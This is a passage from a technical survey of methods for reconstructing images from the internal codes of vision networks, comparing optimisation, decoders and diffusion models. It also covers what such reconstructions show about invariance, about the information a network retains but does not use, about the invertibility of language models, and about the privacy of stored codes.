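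A more direct test of invariance, which needs no reconstruction, is to move the flamingo within the photograph, run the network on both versions and measure the distance between their codes. If this distance is smaller than the inversion error, the moved flamingo's code matches the original at least as closely as the reconstruction's code does. If it is much larger, the layer does record the flamingo's position, and the reconstructions have failed to recover it.

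### Unnatural images that match the code

With a weak penalty, images recovered from the deep codes still match those codes very closely but barely resemble natural pictures. In the last layer, a penalty of 0.5 gave an average error of 5.3%, compared with 8.5% for a penalty of 50, which produced pictures that people can interpret.

Tatu and colleagues had found something similar for SIFT. By adding carefully constructed noise, they could make the codes of any two images nearly identical. This seems to contradict the claim that one can recover a photograph from its SIFT code, but Mahendran and Vedaldi reply that such noise is very unlikely to occur in a natural image. That justifies looking only for natural pre-images if the aim is to learn how a network treats photographs. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker could fool the network should look at unnatural ones too.

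Many of the reconstructions also had large green areas, even where the photograph had none. The prior is unlikely to be the cause, because it treats the three colours alike. As Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the prior, random noise came to dominate the images, but the green remained. They found the same effect with ten more photographs without green patches and with a network trained to recognise scenes, and concluded that the green is a property of the networks.

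They don't explain where the green comes from. It may come from the grass and foliage that are common in the training photographs. Training a network of the same design on photographs without vegetation could test this. Until then, a green area below a Labrador in a deep inversion is weak evidence that the code contains information about a lawn. The evidence would be stronger if a photograph of the same dog on snow, inverted with the same settings and the same noise, came out white below the dog.

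### Inverting part of a layer

The optimisation can also match only some of a layer's activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this to see how much of the picture a small group of units covers. At each convolutional layer, they matched only the activations at the central 5 × 5 positions, across all channels. Only the prior shapes the parts of the picture that don't affect these activations, so those parts become flat.

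In the first layer, five neighbouring positions in a row are 4 pixels apart and each covers 11 pixels across, so together they span 4 × 4 + 11 = 27 pixels. In the third layer, the positions are 16 pixels apart and each covers 99 pixels, so the total is 4 × 16 + 99 = 163. In the fifth, the spacing is still 16 pixels but each position covers 163, so the total is 4 × 16 + 163 = 227, the full width of the image. At some layers, however, the area with visible detail was considerably smaller than calculated.

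Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the effective receptive field is smaller than the theoretical one. This is plausible, since a pixel at the edge of the field reaches a unit through far fewer of the overlapping filters than a central pixel does. But the pictures may exaggerate the effect, because the prior also flattens areas whose influence is weak but not zero.

In another experiment, they separately inverted the two halves of a layer's channels. Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, each with half the channels, and the two halves of the network exchange no information until after the second layer. Inversions from one half mainly recovered colour, while those from the other recovered sharp edges and brightness, although nobody had designed the network to separate them. Someone who inverted only the half that recovered edges and brightness could wrongly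 conclude that the early layers discard colour.

### The 2016 revision

The final version of the follow-up paper, from 2016, changed several parts of the method. The adjustable weight, C, now applies to the match between codes instead of the prior, so a larger C means a weaker prior. The program places a hard limit on pixel values and shifts the image randomly before each step, an idea borrowed from Mordvintsev and colleagues. It also adapts the step size for each colour value separately. It takes 300 steps, then 50 more without shifts at a tenth of the learning rate. On an ordinary processor, this takes a few seconds for shallow layers and a few minutes for deep ones.

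On HOG, the new version had an average error of 36.6%, compared with 60.1% for HOGgle. The first paper reported 66.2% for HOGgle, which hadn't changed since, so the difference probably comes from a new way of measuring. The 2016 error is relative to the size of the target code instead of the average distance between codes. The error of Mahendran and Vedaldi's method rose while HOGgle's fell, so the revised settings apparently matched HOG codes less closely than the original ones.

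The 2016 paper also tested whether the prior makes the pictures easier to understand. Thirteen people unfamiliar with this research saw pairs of inversions of the same photograph from the same AlexNet layer, made with no prior, a weak one or a strong one. From each pair, they chose the image "whose content is more easily understood". At all four stages tested, some prior was better than none, and for the deepest stages people clearly preferred the strong one.

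This supports using a prior, but the participants judged only how easily they could understand a picture, not whether they had understood it correctly. In a stricter test, they would see the inversion and then try to pick the original from several similar photographs. If a strong prior makes people more confident but no better at picking the original, it is producing the plausible but misleading pictures that Lipton warned about.

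The number of layers between an image and its code is a poor guide to how much detail the code retains, as a comparison of three networks on a photograph of a red fox shows. Inversions from VGG-M were sharper than those from AlexNet, as expected from VGG-M's denser grid of filters. VGG-VD-16 lost detail much more gradually. Its last three convolutional layers come after many more layers than the fifth layers of AlexNet and VGG-M, but their inversions looked similar and preserved the fox's nose and eyes better than VGG-M's did.

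Comparisons like this are only fair if the prior is the same for every network. In a conference tutorial, *Understanding models via visualizations and attribution*, Vedaldi (2019) warned that inversions reflect the chosen prior as well as the network. He showed AlexNet inversions made with a different prior, the deep image prior, in which the program adjusts the weights of an untrained image-generating network instead of the pixels. Even without training, that network's structure makes natural-looking images easier to produce than noise.

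Vedaldi ranks priors by how much the resulting picture illustrates the prior rather than the network under study. The deep image prior ranks lowest, generators trained on ImageNet rank higher, and a prior that allows only actual ImageNet photographs ranks highest. With that last prior, the program would return the photograph with the closest code, which would be sharp however much detail the layer had lost.

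## Reconstructing images with trained decoders and generative models

Optimisation starts again from noise for every image. The alternative is to train a second network, a decoder, on pairs of codes and photographs, so that it can turn a new code into a picture in a single pass. But a code usually has many pre-images, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had pointed out, so the decoder has no single inverse to learn. The picture it produces depends on the photographs it was trained on and on how its training penalises mistakes.

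### Predicting the average image

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each AlexNet layer. They ran ImageNet's training photographs through the network, saved each layer's outputs, and trained its decoder to minimise the squared difference between the reconstructed and original pixels (a pixel loss). The decoder for the eighth layer passes the 1,000 class scores through three fully connected layers and rearranges the resulting 4,096 numbers into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels. It then doubles the grid's width and height five times to produce a 128 × 128 pixel image. Each doubling puts zeros between the values and applies filters that fill in the gaps.

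Training took 15 to 60 passes through the data. Once trained, a decoder reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's method took 6 seconds. A decoder doesn't need the gradient of the network it inverts, so it works even for descriptors that have no gradient.

The pixel loss makes the pictures blurry. Suppose an image has two pixels and its code is their sum. Of the training images with code 10, three quarters are (9, 1) and one quarter are (1, 9).

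| Output for code 10 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The average, (7, 3) | 24 |
| Always (9, 1) | 32 |
| (9, 1) three quarters of the time, otherwise (1, 9) | 48 |

The average of the images that could have produced a code, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image, has the lowest mean squared error, although no training image looks like it. If a code fixes the position of an edge only to within ten pixels, the decoder draws a gradual transition about ten pixels wide. They therefore treat the amount of blur as a sign of how invariant the layer is. This is reasonable for a large, well-trained decoder, but a weak one also blurs details that the code contains.

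### Colour and position in AlexNet's last layers

The decoders' pixel errors were 35% for the fifth layer after pooling, 51% for the sixth layer, 56% for the seventh and 58% for the eighth, where 100% is the average distance between two test images. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions had errors of 71% to 84% for the same layers. The decoders' reconstructions from the last layers are blurry but show the right colours and the rough positions of large objects.

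To see how colour affects the class scores, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. The reconstructions from the eighth layer had the right colour each time. They then set either the five highest scores or all the others to zero. The reconstruction depended far more on the other 995 scores than on the top five, so information about the picture's appearance is mostly in the small differences between the scores of the lower-scoring classes.

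Replacing all the non-zero activations in the sixth layer with one fixed value hardly changed the reconstructions. The decoder therefore relies much more on which units are active than on how active they are.

They also trained AlexNet and the decoder together, so that AlexNet's weights could adapt to reconstruction. This gave much lower errors for the deep layers. The difference is an estimate of how much detail AlexNet loses because it was trained only to classify images.

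### Losses that reward sharpness

A low pixel error doesn't guarantee a good picture. For black and white stripes, a plain grey image has half the error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe's width. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, give this example and propose a loss with three terms:

λ₁ ‖C(G(φ)) − C(x)‖² − λ₂ log D(G(φ)) + λ₃ ‖G(φ) − x‖²

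Here φ is the code, G the decoder and x the original photograph. The first term compares the output and the original in the features of another network, C, for which they mostly used AlexNet's fifth layer. The second term uses a discriminator, D, a network trained alongside the decoder to tell the decoder's pictures from real photographs. D gives the probability that a picture is real, so the decoder's loss falls when D gives the decoder's pictures a higher probability. The third term is the earlier pixel loss.

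Dropping any of the loss terms made the results worse. With only the pixel and discriminator terms, the pictures were sharp but did not show the objects in the original. Without the discriminator term, they were very noisy. Without the pixel term, training was less stable and the pictures had artefacts at the borders. The table shows the errors for AlexNet's sixth layer.

| Method | Pixel error | Error between codes |
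|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimisation | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder with the pixel loss only | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder with all three terms | 55% | 48% |

The blurred picture has the lowest pixel error, but its code is nearly as far from the target as the code of an unrelated photograph. Optimisation produces an image whose code is close to the target but whose pixel error is high. The combined loss is a compromise between the two.

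Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that even AlexNet's class probabilities contain rich information about texture, colour and position. The earlier decoders already supported this for colour and position. The evidence for texture is weaker, because the discriminator rewards any realistic texture, whether or not it was in the photograph.

They also passed the reconstructions through AlexNet and the decoder again, up to 20 times. The pictures changed little after several rounds, whereas those from a decoder trained with only the pixel loss soon drifted away from the original. However, an invented detail can also be stable, because once it is in the picture, it can enter the next code.

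### An untrained network as the prior

The deep image prior comes from a 2018 paper by Ulyanov and colleagues, and Vedaldi used it in his tutorial. It needs no training photographs. An untrained image-generating network g receives a fixed block of noise, z. The program adjusts the network's initially random weights θ to minimise ‖Φ(g(z; θ)) − Φ₀‖², where Φ₀ is the target code. The final picture is g(z; θ) with the adjusted weights.

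The network enlarges a coarse grid in stages and applies the same small filters everywhere, so neighbouring pixels depend on many of the same numbers. Smooth areas and repeated textures appear after relatively few optimisation steps, while pixel-by-pixel noise takes many more. A large network can eventually produce noise as well, so the result depends on when the program stops.

Because this prior contains no information about particular objects, a dog in the picture must come from the network under study. However, every picture needs its own optimisation, and the search can fail. *Readout Representation* (2025) applied the method to DINOv2 and CLIP, two widely used image encoders, which are networks that produce representations for other programs. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, and CLIP was trained to match images with their captions. With CLIP, the results were unstable and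 often a single flat colour.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) also used optimisation instead of a trained decoder, and it recovered the main elements of scenes, their layout and their colours from CLIP codes of just 512 numbers. Fine details differed between the two reconstructions of each image. A reconstruction that shows only a flat colour therefore does not mean that CLIP discards the picture.

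### Drawing many images from one code

A decoder that gives one picture per code can't show which details the code doesn't determine. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that adding random noise as an input doesn't solve this, because each training code comes with only one photograph and their loss doesn't reward variety. A probabilistic generative model can produce different pictures from the same code. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) used one that generates a picture pixel by pixel, but such models worked mainly on very small images.

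Most later work uses diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise added to a photograph. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. For inversion, the model also receives the code at every step. Different starting noise leads to different pictures from the same code.

In the two-pixel example, an ideal model would produce (9, 1) three quarters of the time and (1, 9) otherwise. Its expected squared error is 48, twice that of the average. The same factor of two holds for any ideal model that samples in this way, so blurred pictures score better on pixel error than sharp samples, even when the samples are perfect.

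Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained diffusion models to generate images from the 2,048-number codes that several versions of ResNet-50, a CNN, produced for ImageNet photographs. To test the generated images, they encoded each one and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their codes were to its code. For DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the photograph that had supplied the original code had an average rank of 1.00, so it was almost always the nearest. For a network trained with labels, the average rank was 5.65.

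The samples from DINO's code kept the animal's pose and size. When Bordes and colleagues turned a photograph grey or changed its scale, the samples changed accordingly. This was surprising because DINO's training rewards similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of a photograph. The expected invariance appeared mostly in the projector, a small network that sits on top of the encoder during training and that users normally discard.

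The samples for the network trained with labels varied much more, especially in the background. Bordes and colleagues conclude that this network retains less information about the background. That is plausible, but these samples also matched their target codes less well, so some of the variation may come from the diffusion model.

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses the whole grid of activations before the final pooling step to try to preserve more of the layout. The researchers started from MiniSD, a ready-made diffusion model that generates pictures from text, kept its weights fixed and trained an additional network to feed in the grid. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors for each encoder. They then reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the codes of each original and its reconstruction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors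 with the same direction. They also checked how often the encoder's top prediction was the same for both images.

| Encoder | Similarity, full grid | Same class, full grid | Similarity, pooled | Same class, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% |

Reconstructions from ConvNeXt and from SwinV2, a vision transformer, also resembled the originals in colour and fine detail. Those from ResNet-50 had the right layout but often the wrong textures and colours.

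Neukirch and colleagues argue that pooled codes are too coarse for many purposes. Their results support this only for their own set-up, since Bordes and colleagues produced close likenesses from pooled codes. The two studies used different encoders and different generators. Bordes and colleagues trained the whole diffusion model on the codes, while *FeatInv* copied the pooled vector to every position of a grid and relied on a fixed model.

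### Comparing recent encoders

Reconstruction is also a way to compare encoders, if their decoders have the same design and training. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, compared SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, with its successor SigLIP2. The two have the same architecture, but SigLIP2's training added other tasks, including captioning images and predicting their hidden parts. The researchers trained decoders with a pixel loss on 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection and judged each reconstruction by how similar its CLIP or SigLIP2 code was to the original image's.

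SigLIP2 did better at all four resolutions, whichever encoder was used to score the reconstructions. The extra training tasks are a likely reason, though SigLIP2 was also trained on multilingual data and SigLIP only on English. All these differences were statistically significant, but with 1,000 samples even a small difference can be, so the p-values don't show how much better SigLIP2's reconstructions are.

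Their experiment with colours is more revealing. Using 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue swapped, they computed a single matrix that maps the SigLIP2 codes of the originals to those of the copies. When they applied this matrix to the codes of new photographs, the decoded images had red and blue swapped. A decoder that inferred colour from the objects alone would have restored the usual colours.

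Since 2025, much of the work on decoders for frozen encoders has come from people who want to generate images. In a representation autoencoder, a diffusion model generates codes and a decoder turns them into pictures. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for three encoders and compared them with SD-VAE, an autoencoder built for reconstruction. They used rFID, which is lower when the statistics of the reconstructions as a group are closer to those of the originals. SD-VAE scored 0.62, compared with 0.49 for DINOv2, 0.53 for SigLIP2 and 0.16 for MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

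Zheng and colleagues take MAE's score as evidence against the view that such encoders can't recover pixel-level detail. But rFID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original. If a decoder turned every red hat blue and every blue hat red, rFID might hardly change. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares each reconstruction with its original pixel by pixel, and higher is better. *DecQ* (2026) reports 26.90 dB for SD-VAE and 19.13 dB for the DINOv2 version of the autoencoder, which correspond to typical errors of about 12 and 28 per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255. The DINOv2 version's reconstructions are therefore as realistic as SD-VAE's, but much less accurate.

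Other results for DINO encoders show the same gap. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) describes a reconstruction from DINOv2's last layer in which a hat changed colour. In *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026), two image generators given DINOv2 codes scored 16.86 and 14.33 dB. The paper calls the local information in these reconstructions "very good", which is too favourable given typical pixel errors of about 37 and 49 out of 255.

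Earlier layers contain more detail. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) improved reconstruction by combining several of an encoder's last layers. *HiRAE* (2026) combined all 24 layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and raised PSNR from 22.67 to 26.38 dB. Detail in such a reconstruction shows that at least one of the combined layers contains it, but not necessarily the last one.

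The decoder may also cause a poor reconstruction. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) tested three decoders on the code from one middle layer of DINOv3. Two decoders trained on fixed combinations of layers reached 17.50 and 14.31 dB, while a third trained on many different combinations reached 25.13 dB. Bordes and colleagues found a similar problem with flat, coloured maps of street scenes. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet couldn't reconstruct them from DINO's codes, but one trained on such maps could, using the same encoder.

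### Detail that the code does not contain

The more a decoder learns about photographs, the more it can add that is missing from its input. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted greyscale descriptors such as HOG, which contain no colour, yet the decoders often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly. Some people stayed grey, and the colours were occasionally wrong. Dosovitskiy and Brox's AlexNet decoders also produced somewhat realistic pictures from random codes not taken from any photograph.

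With a diffusion model, such additions are harder to spot because the whole picture is sharp. The usual remedy is to draw many samples from one code. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) interprets qualities common to all the samples as contained in the representation, and qualities that vary as absent from it. *un²CLIP* (2025) likewise describes how decoding several images from one CLIP code can show what is missing from the code.

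The rule is a good start, but it can fail in both directions. If nearly all fire engines in the training photographs are red, the decoder will produce red ones every time from a code that specifies only "fire engine". A detail may also vary even though the code contains it, because the decoder hasn't learned to extract it.

A more careful procedure combines several checks. For example, one might want to know whether the code for a photograph of a red car contains the car's colour.

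1. Draw 20 samples from the code with different starting noise. If the colour varies, this decoder gives no evidence that the code contains it.
2. Run each sample through the encoder and measure the distance between its code and the target. For comparison, measure the same distance for slightly shifted or brightened copies of the original and for other photographs of cars. A sample whose code is no closer than another car's doesn't count as a reconstruction.
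3. Draw 20 samples without the code, for example with only the text prompt "a car", using the same starting noise. If 19 are red, the red in the first set means little. If only five are, the code probably contributed to it.
4. Recolour the original photograph blue, compute its code and draw another 20 samples. If these are blue, colour information reached the decoder through the code. If they are still red, the decoder is supplying the colour.

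The last check is the strongest because it changes only the colour. Without it, a red reconstruction might mean only that the code contains "sports car" and the decoder added red because most sports cars in its training data were red. An unusual colour, as with the blue apple, makes the test more convincing because the decoder's prior favours a different colour.

Studies often omit a comparison in which the generator receives no code, though it can change how a result looks. Neukirch and colleagues included one. They gave MiniSD prompts that named a class, with no code, and ResNet-50's top prediction was the named class for 68% of the pictures. When MiniSD received ResNet-50's code and a generic prompt, the top prediction matched the one for the original photograph in 63% of cases. The two tests aren't identical, but they show that a generator can match the class without any detail from a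 particular photograph, so cosine similarity to that photograph's code is better evidence than a matching class.

Researchers can also measure what information an encoder retains without reconstructing images. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* reports that a linear formula could predict 57.4% of the variance in an early layer of DINOv3 from the last layer, while the photograph's class alone accounted for 4.2%. Most of what the formula recovered must therefore be more specific than the class.

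### Cost, sharpness and conclusions

| Method | Cost | Typical picture from a deep layer | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation of pixels | No training; about 6 seconds per image in 2015 | Rearranged parts, often in the wrong colours | This image has nearly the same code |
| Deep image prior | No training; a new optimisation for each image | Natural-looking but less detailed; sometimes fails | As above, with no learned knowledge of objects |
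| Decoder with a pixel loss | Training for each layer, then about 5 milliseconds per image | Blurred, with roughly correct colours and positions | These properties are predictable from the code, given the training photographs |
| Decoder with a discriminator | Longer training, then one pass per image | Sharp | This is one plausible original |
| Diffusion model | Days of training, then about 4 seconds per sample for *FeatInv* | Sharp and varied | These are several plausible originals, if their codes match |

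Optimisation is the easiest choice for a handful of photographs and an unfamiliar network. For thousands of photographs, a decoder with a pixel loss soon saves more time than its training takes, and its blur reflects uncertainty better than invented detail does. A diffusion model is worth using to find which properties vary among images with the same code, provided that someone runs the comparisons above. None of the methods shows whether the encoder's own predictions depend on the recovered detail.

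These results also matter for privacy, because an organisation that deletes its users' photographs but keeps their codes may still hold much of what the photographs showed. Anyone who obtains the codes and can run the encoder can train a decoder on other photographs and their codes, without the encoder's weights or gradients. Pooling is not a reliable safeguard, since Bordes and colleagues obtained close likenesses from pooled codes, and even AlexNet's 1,000 class scores reveal colours and rough positions. A reconstructed face might be partly invented, so a sharp portrait doesn't prove that the code identifies the person. But a room's layout or the colour of someone's clothes can also be sensitive, so stored codes should have the same protection as the photographs unless tests with strong decoders show that they reveal much less.

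## What a successful reconstruction proves

Suppose an inversion from AlexNet's seventh layer shows a Labrador on a lawn, just as in the original photograph. It is tempting to conclude that the lawn helps the network to recognise the dog. The argument for this has three steps:

1. The picture made from the code shows a lawn.
2. So the code contains information about the lawn.
3. So the network uses this information to produce its answer.

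### Whether the information is in the code

A lawn in a single reconstruction proves little about the code, because the lawn may have come from the prior. Comparing reconstructions of dogs on lawns with those of dogs on snow gives better evidence, but only if the dogs are the same breed. If most Labradors in a decoder's training data stand on grass and most huskies on snow, the decoder could draw the right ground from a code that records only the breed.

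Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues report a reconstruction that depended surprisingly little on the activations (*Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017). They passed the activations of a late pooling layer in VGG-VD-16 through the next layer's filters, estimated the original activations from the output, and gave the estimate to a trained decoder. The estimate's error was 105% of the length of the original activation vector, so a vector of zeros would have been slightly closer. Yet the error in the image was only 38%, and it rose only to 44% with random activations. The decoder also used the positions from which max pooling had taken its values when processing the original photograph, and these were enough to produce rough shapes.

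### Information that the network keeps but does not use

A small example shows why the last step of the argument fails. Suppose a layer turns two pixels into their sum and their difference. The image (9, 1) then has the code (10, 8), from which we can recover the pixels exactly, as (10 + 8)/2 = 9 and (10 − 8)/2 = 1. If the class score is three times the sum, it is 30. Changing the difference to −8 turns the image into (1, 9), but the score is still 30. The layer keeps the whole image even though the difference has no effect on the score.

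Inversion can work even on an untrained network. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) replaced the weights of VGG-19, a CNN with 16 convolutional layers, with random numbers. They started from white noise and minimised only the distance between its code and the original image's code, without an image prior. They reported that all the convolutional and pooling layers retained photographically accurate information, and that even the first two fully connected layers gave rough outlines. With trained weights, the same method barely recovered outlines from the last pooling layer.

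For each layer, He and his colleagues drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a photograph of a monkey, which favours networks that are easy to invert. This selection doesn't explain the whole result, because purely random weights also gave smaller errors than trained ones on the one photograph for which they report the comparison. A sharp reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a layer has learned anything.

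Gilbert and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why random filters preserve so much information. A ReLU replaces every negative value with 0, but a pair of filters with opposite weights keeps the value recoverable. If w·x is −3, the unit with weights w outputs 0 and the unit with weights −w outputs 3. Subtracting the second output from the first gives −3.

For a layer with max pooling, they assume that the input is a combination of relatively few filter patterns. Random filters are then likely to preserve the lengths of such combinations approximately, changing the squared length by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. If the same δ applies throughout the proof, one pass back through the filters recovers the input with a relative error of at most

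5δ/(1 − δ) × √((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))

The bound is 28% for δ = 0.05. For δ = 0.15 it is more than 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. The proof covers only a single layer, but it does not depend on training.

Training the filters matters a good deal for classification. With three layers of fixed random filters, a trained classifier labelled 74.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.3% when the filters were trained too. With one layer, the figures were 66.5% and 68.1%.

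### A classifier that keeps everything until the end

A good classifier doesn't have to discard details such as the lawn, so a detail that survives to a late layer isn't necessarily useful. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) showed this with a CNN that loses no information before its final step.

Each block of i-RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b. It outputs b and a + F(b), where F is a small stack of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs. Because the output includes b, subtracting F(b) recovers a, even though F may not be invertible. With F(b) = b², for instance, the input (4, 3) becomes (3, 13), and 13 − 3² gives back the 4. i-RevNet also replaces the pooling of an ordinary CNN with a step that moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which shrinks the grid without discarding any values.

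| Network | Weights | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, larger version | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, smaller version | 29 million | 26.7% |

The larger version matched ResNet-50's accuracy with about seven times as many weights, while the smaller one came within two percentage points and was nearly the same size as ResNet-50. From the smaller version's last convolutional layer, the inverse recovered ImageNet photographs with a relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶. It recovered images of pure noise almost as accurately (5 × 10⁻⁶), and the formula would work with any weights, so perfect recovery from this network reveals nothing about what it has learned.

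Little of what i-RevNet retains is necessary for classification. In a test with 100 classes, the researchers averaged the last layer's channels over the image and used PCA to reduce the result to fewer components. The accuracy of a new classifier trained on these components dropped significantly only when they kept fewer than about 200.

### Language models

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for language models that process text from left to right. Two different prompts almost certainly give different activations at the last token, both in a network with random weights and after any finite number of training steps.

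The proof considers how the distance between two prompts' activations varies with the weights. With smooth activation functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights of measure zero. Since one can construct weights that separate the two prompts, the second case holds, and random weights have probability zero of falling in that set. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. AlexNet's ReLUs are not smooth, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the extension to vision transformers remains open.

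In tests on 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, no two prompts gave the same activations. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, far above the threshold of 10⁻⁶ for counting two prompts' activations as identical.

They also recovered prompts exactly with a program called SIPIT, which works through the prompt one position at a time, trying tokens until the activations match the stored ones. This requires the activations at every position. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

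Nikolaou and colleagues see the result as a sound foundation for interpretability research. It does mean that stored activations need the same protection as the text itself. But if every prompt can be recovered in full from the activations, even in an untrained model, finding a detail there is no reason to think the model relies on it.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) reports that language models are invertible on actual text, but not on arbitrary numerical inputs. An arbitrary input that approximately reproduces a model's output need not resemble the original input. Pixel optimisation also searches through arbitrary inputs, which is why it finds unnatural pre-images when the prior is weak.

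### When a reconstruction fails

A failed reconstruction doesn't show that the information is gone. Nikolaou and colleagues compared SIPIT with HardPrompts, an existing gradient-based method, on 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small. SIPIT recovered every token in 28 seconds, whereas HardPrompts ran for an average of 6,133 seconds and recovered none.

Gradient descent can fail because some details affect the code much less than others. Suppose an image has two properties, a and b, and the code is (10a, 0.01b). With a learning rate of 0.005, gradient descent on the squared distance between codes corrects a in one step but leaves 99% of the error in b after 10,000 steps. The code still contains b exactly, since multiplying the second number by 100 recovers it.

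i-RevNet has this problem to an extreme degree. For a typical photograph, the 1,000 directions of change with the strongest effect on its code, out of about 150,000, account for 80% of the total squared effect, and the strongest 10,000 for 97%. Without the exact inverse, someone using gradient descent would probably conclude that this lossless network had lost most of the fine detail.

A reconstruction can also fail because ReLUs block the gradient or because the prior is too weak or too generic, as when Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimisation missed colours that trained decoders recovered.

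If the final code is still far from the target, the search has failed and we can't conclude anything about the layer. If the codes match but the images don't, the search has found two images that the layer represents in nearly the same way. Later layers receive only the code, so they can barely respond to the difference between the images unless they greatly amplify the small remaining mismatch between the codes. A single well-matched pair is therefore enough to show that the layer discards a difference. Inversion is much less suited to showing what the network uses.

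### Matching images that people cannot recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used inversion to make model metamers, which are images whose activations at some stage of a network nearly match those of a photograph. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to people.

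They made metamers of 400 ImageNet photographs for several stages of ten vision networks. Each search started from noise and ran for 24,000 steps. To stop ReLUs from blocking the search, they let the gradient through at the stage they were matching, even where a unit was at zero. They used no image prior, because a prior can hide the differences that a network ignores. A metamer counted only if its activations matched far better than those of randomly paired images, and if the network gave it the same class as the photograph.

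Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They identified roughly 89% of the original photographs, but their accuracy on the metamers fell from stage to stage in all ten networks and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise.

Other networks also generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Most of the differences that ResNet-50 ignores therefore seem to be ones that it in particular ignores, rather than ones that any network must ignore to recognise objects.

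Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's image prior made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. It also made the activations harder to match. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first ReLU stage met the matching criteria. A recognisable inversion may therefore make a network's invariances seem more like a person's than they are.

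The experiment shows that late layers fail to separate photographs from certain noise-like images. Those images are very unlike a network's normal input, so the same layers may still separate two photographs from each other.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found matching images that look much more natural. They modified i-RevNet so that the first 1,000 numbers in its final layer are the class scores and the remaining numbers have no effect on the answer. The modified network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%.

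Because this network is invertible, they could combine the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and compute the image that has exactly this code. By construction, the image had all 1,000 class scores of the first photograph, but it looked like the second. Surprisingly, nearly everything a person would recognise depends on the numbers that the classifier ignores. An approximate version of the attack, using gradient descent, gave similar results on an ordinary ResNet-152.

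The ignored numbers contain more than backgrounds. A separate classifier trained on them did even better than the network's own class scores, so the network had kept information relevant to its task without using it.

They then tested what happens when a network loses the information it does use. In one version, they added a pixel to each handwritten training digit, at a position that indicated the class, and left the pixel out of the test images. In a second version, the background texture indicated the class during training, and the test images had random textures.

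| Network | Training error | Test error without the pixel | Test error with random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network | 0% to 0.2% | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, revised training | 0% to 0.5% | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The invertible network's final layer contained every stroke of every digit, so an inversion would have been perfect. Yet once the pixel was gone, the network misread more than half of the digits, where guessing would misread 90%. This is clear evidence that a network can retain information without using it. The revised training penalises class information in the final-layer numbers that the classification ignores, which pushes the network to use more of what it retains.

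Training against adversarial perturbations has mixed effects on invariance. Feather and colleagues found that it made metamers easier to recognise. But *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. These findings are compatible because a network that has learned to ignore all small changes may respond less to noise but also miss the short stroke that turns a 3 into an 8.

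### Testing the Labrador's lawn

For the Labrador on the lawn, the first thing to look at is the error in both the code and the pixels.

| Error in the code | Error in the pixels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The code, possibly helped by the prior, determines the image |
| Low | High | The layer largely ignores the differences between the two images |
| High | Low | The prior or the decoder supplied much of the image |
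| High | High | The search or the decoder failed |

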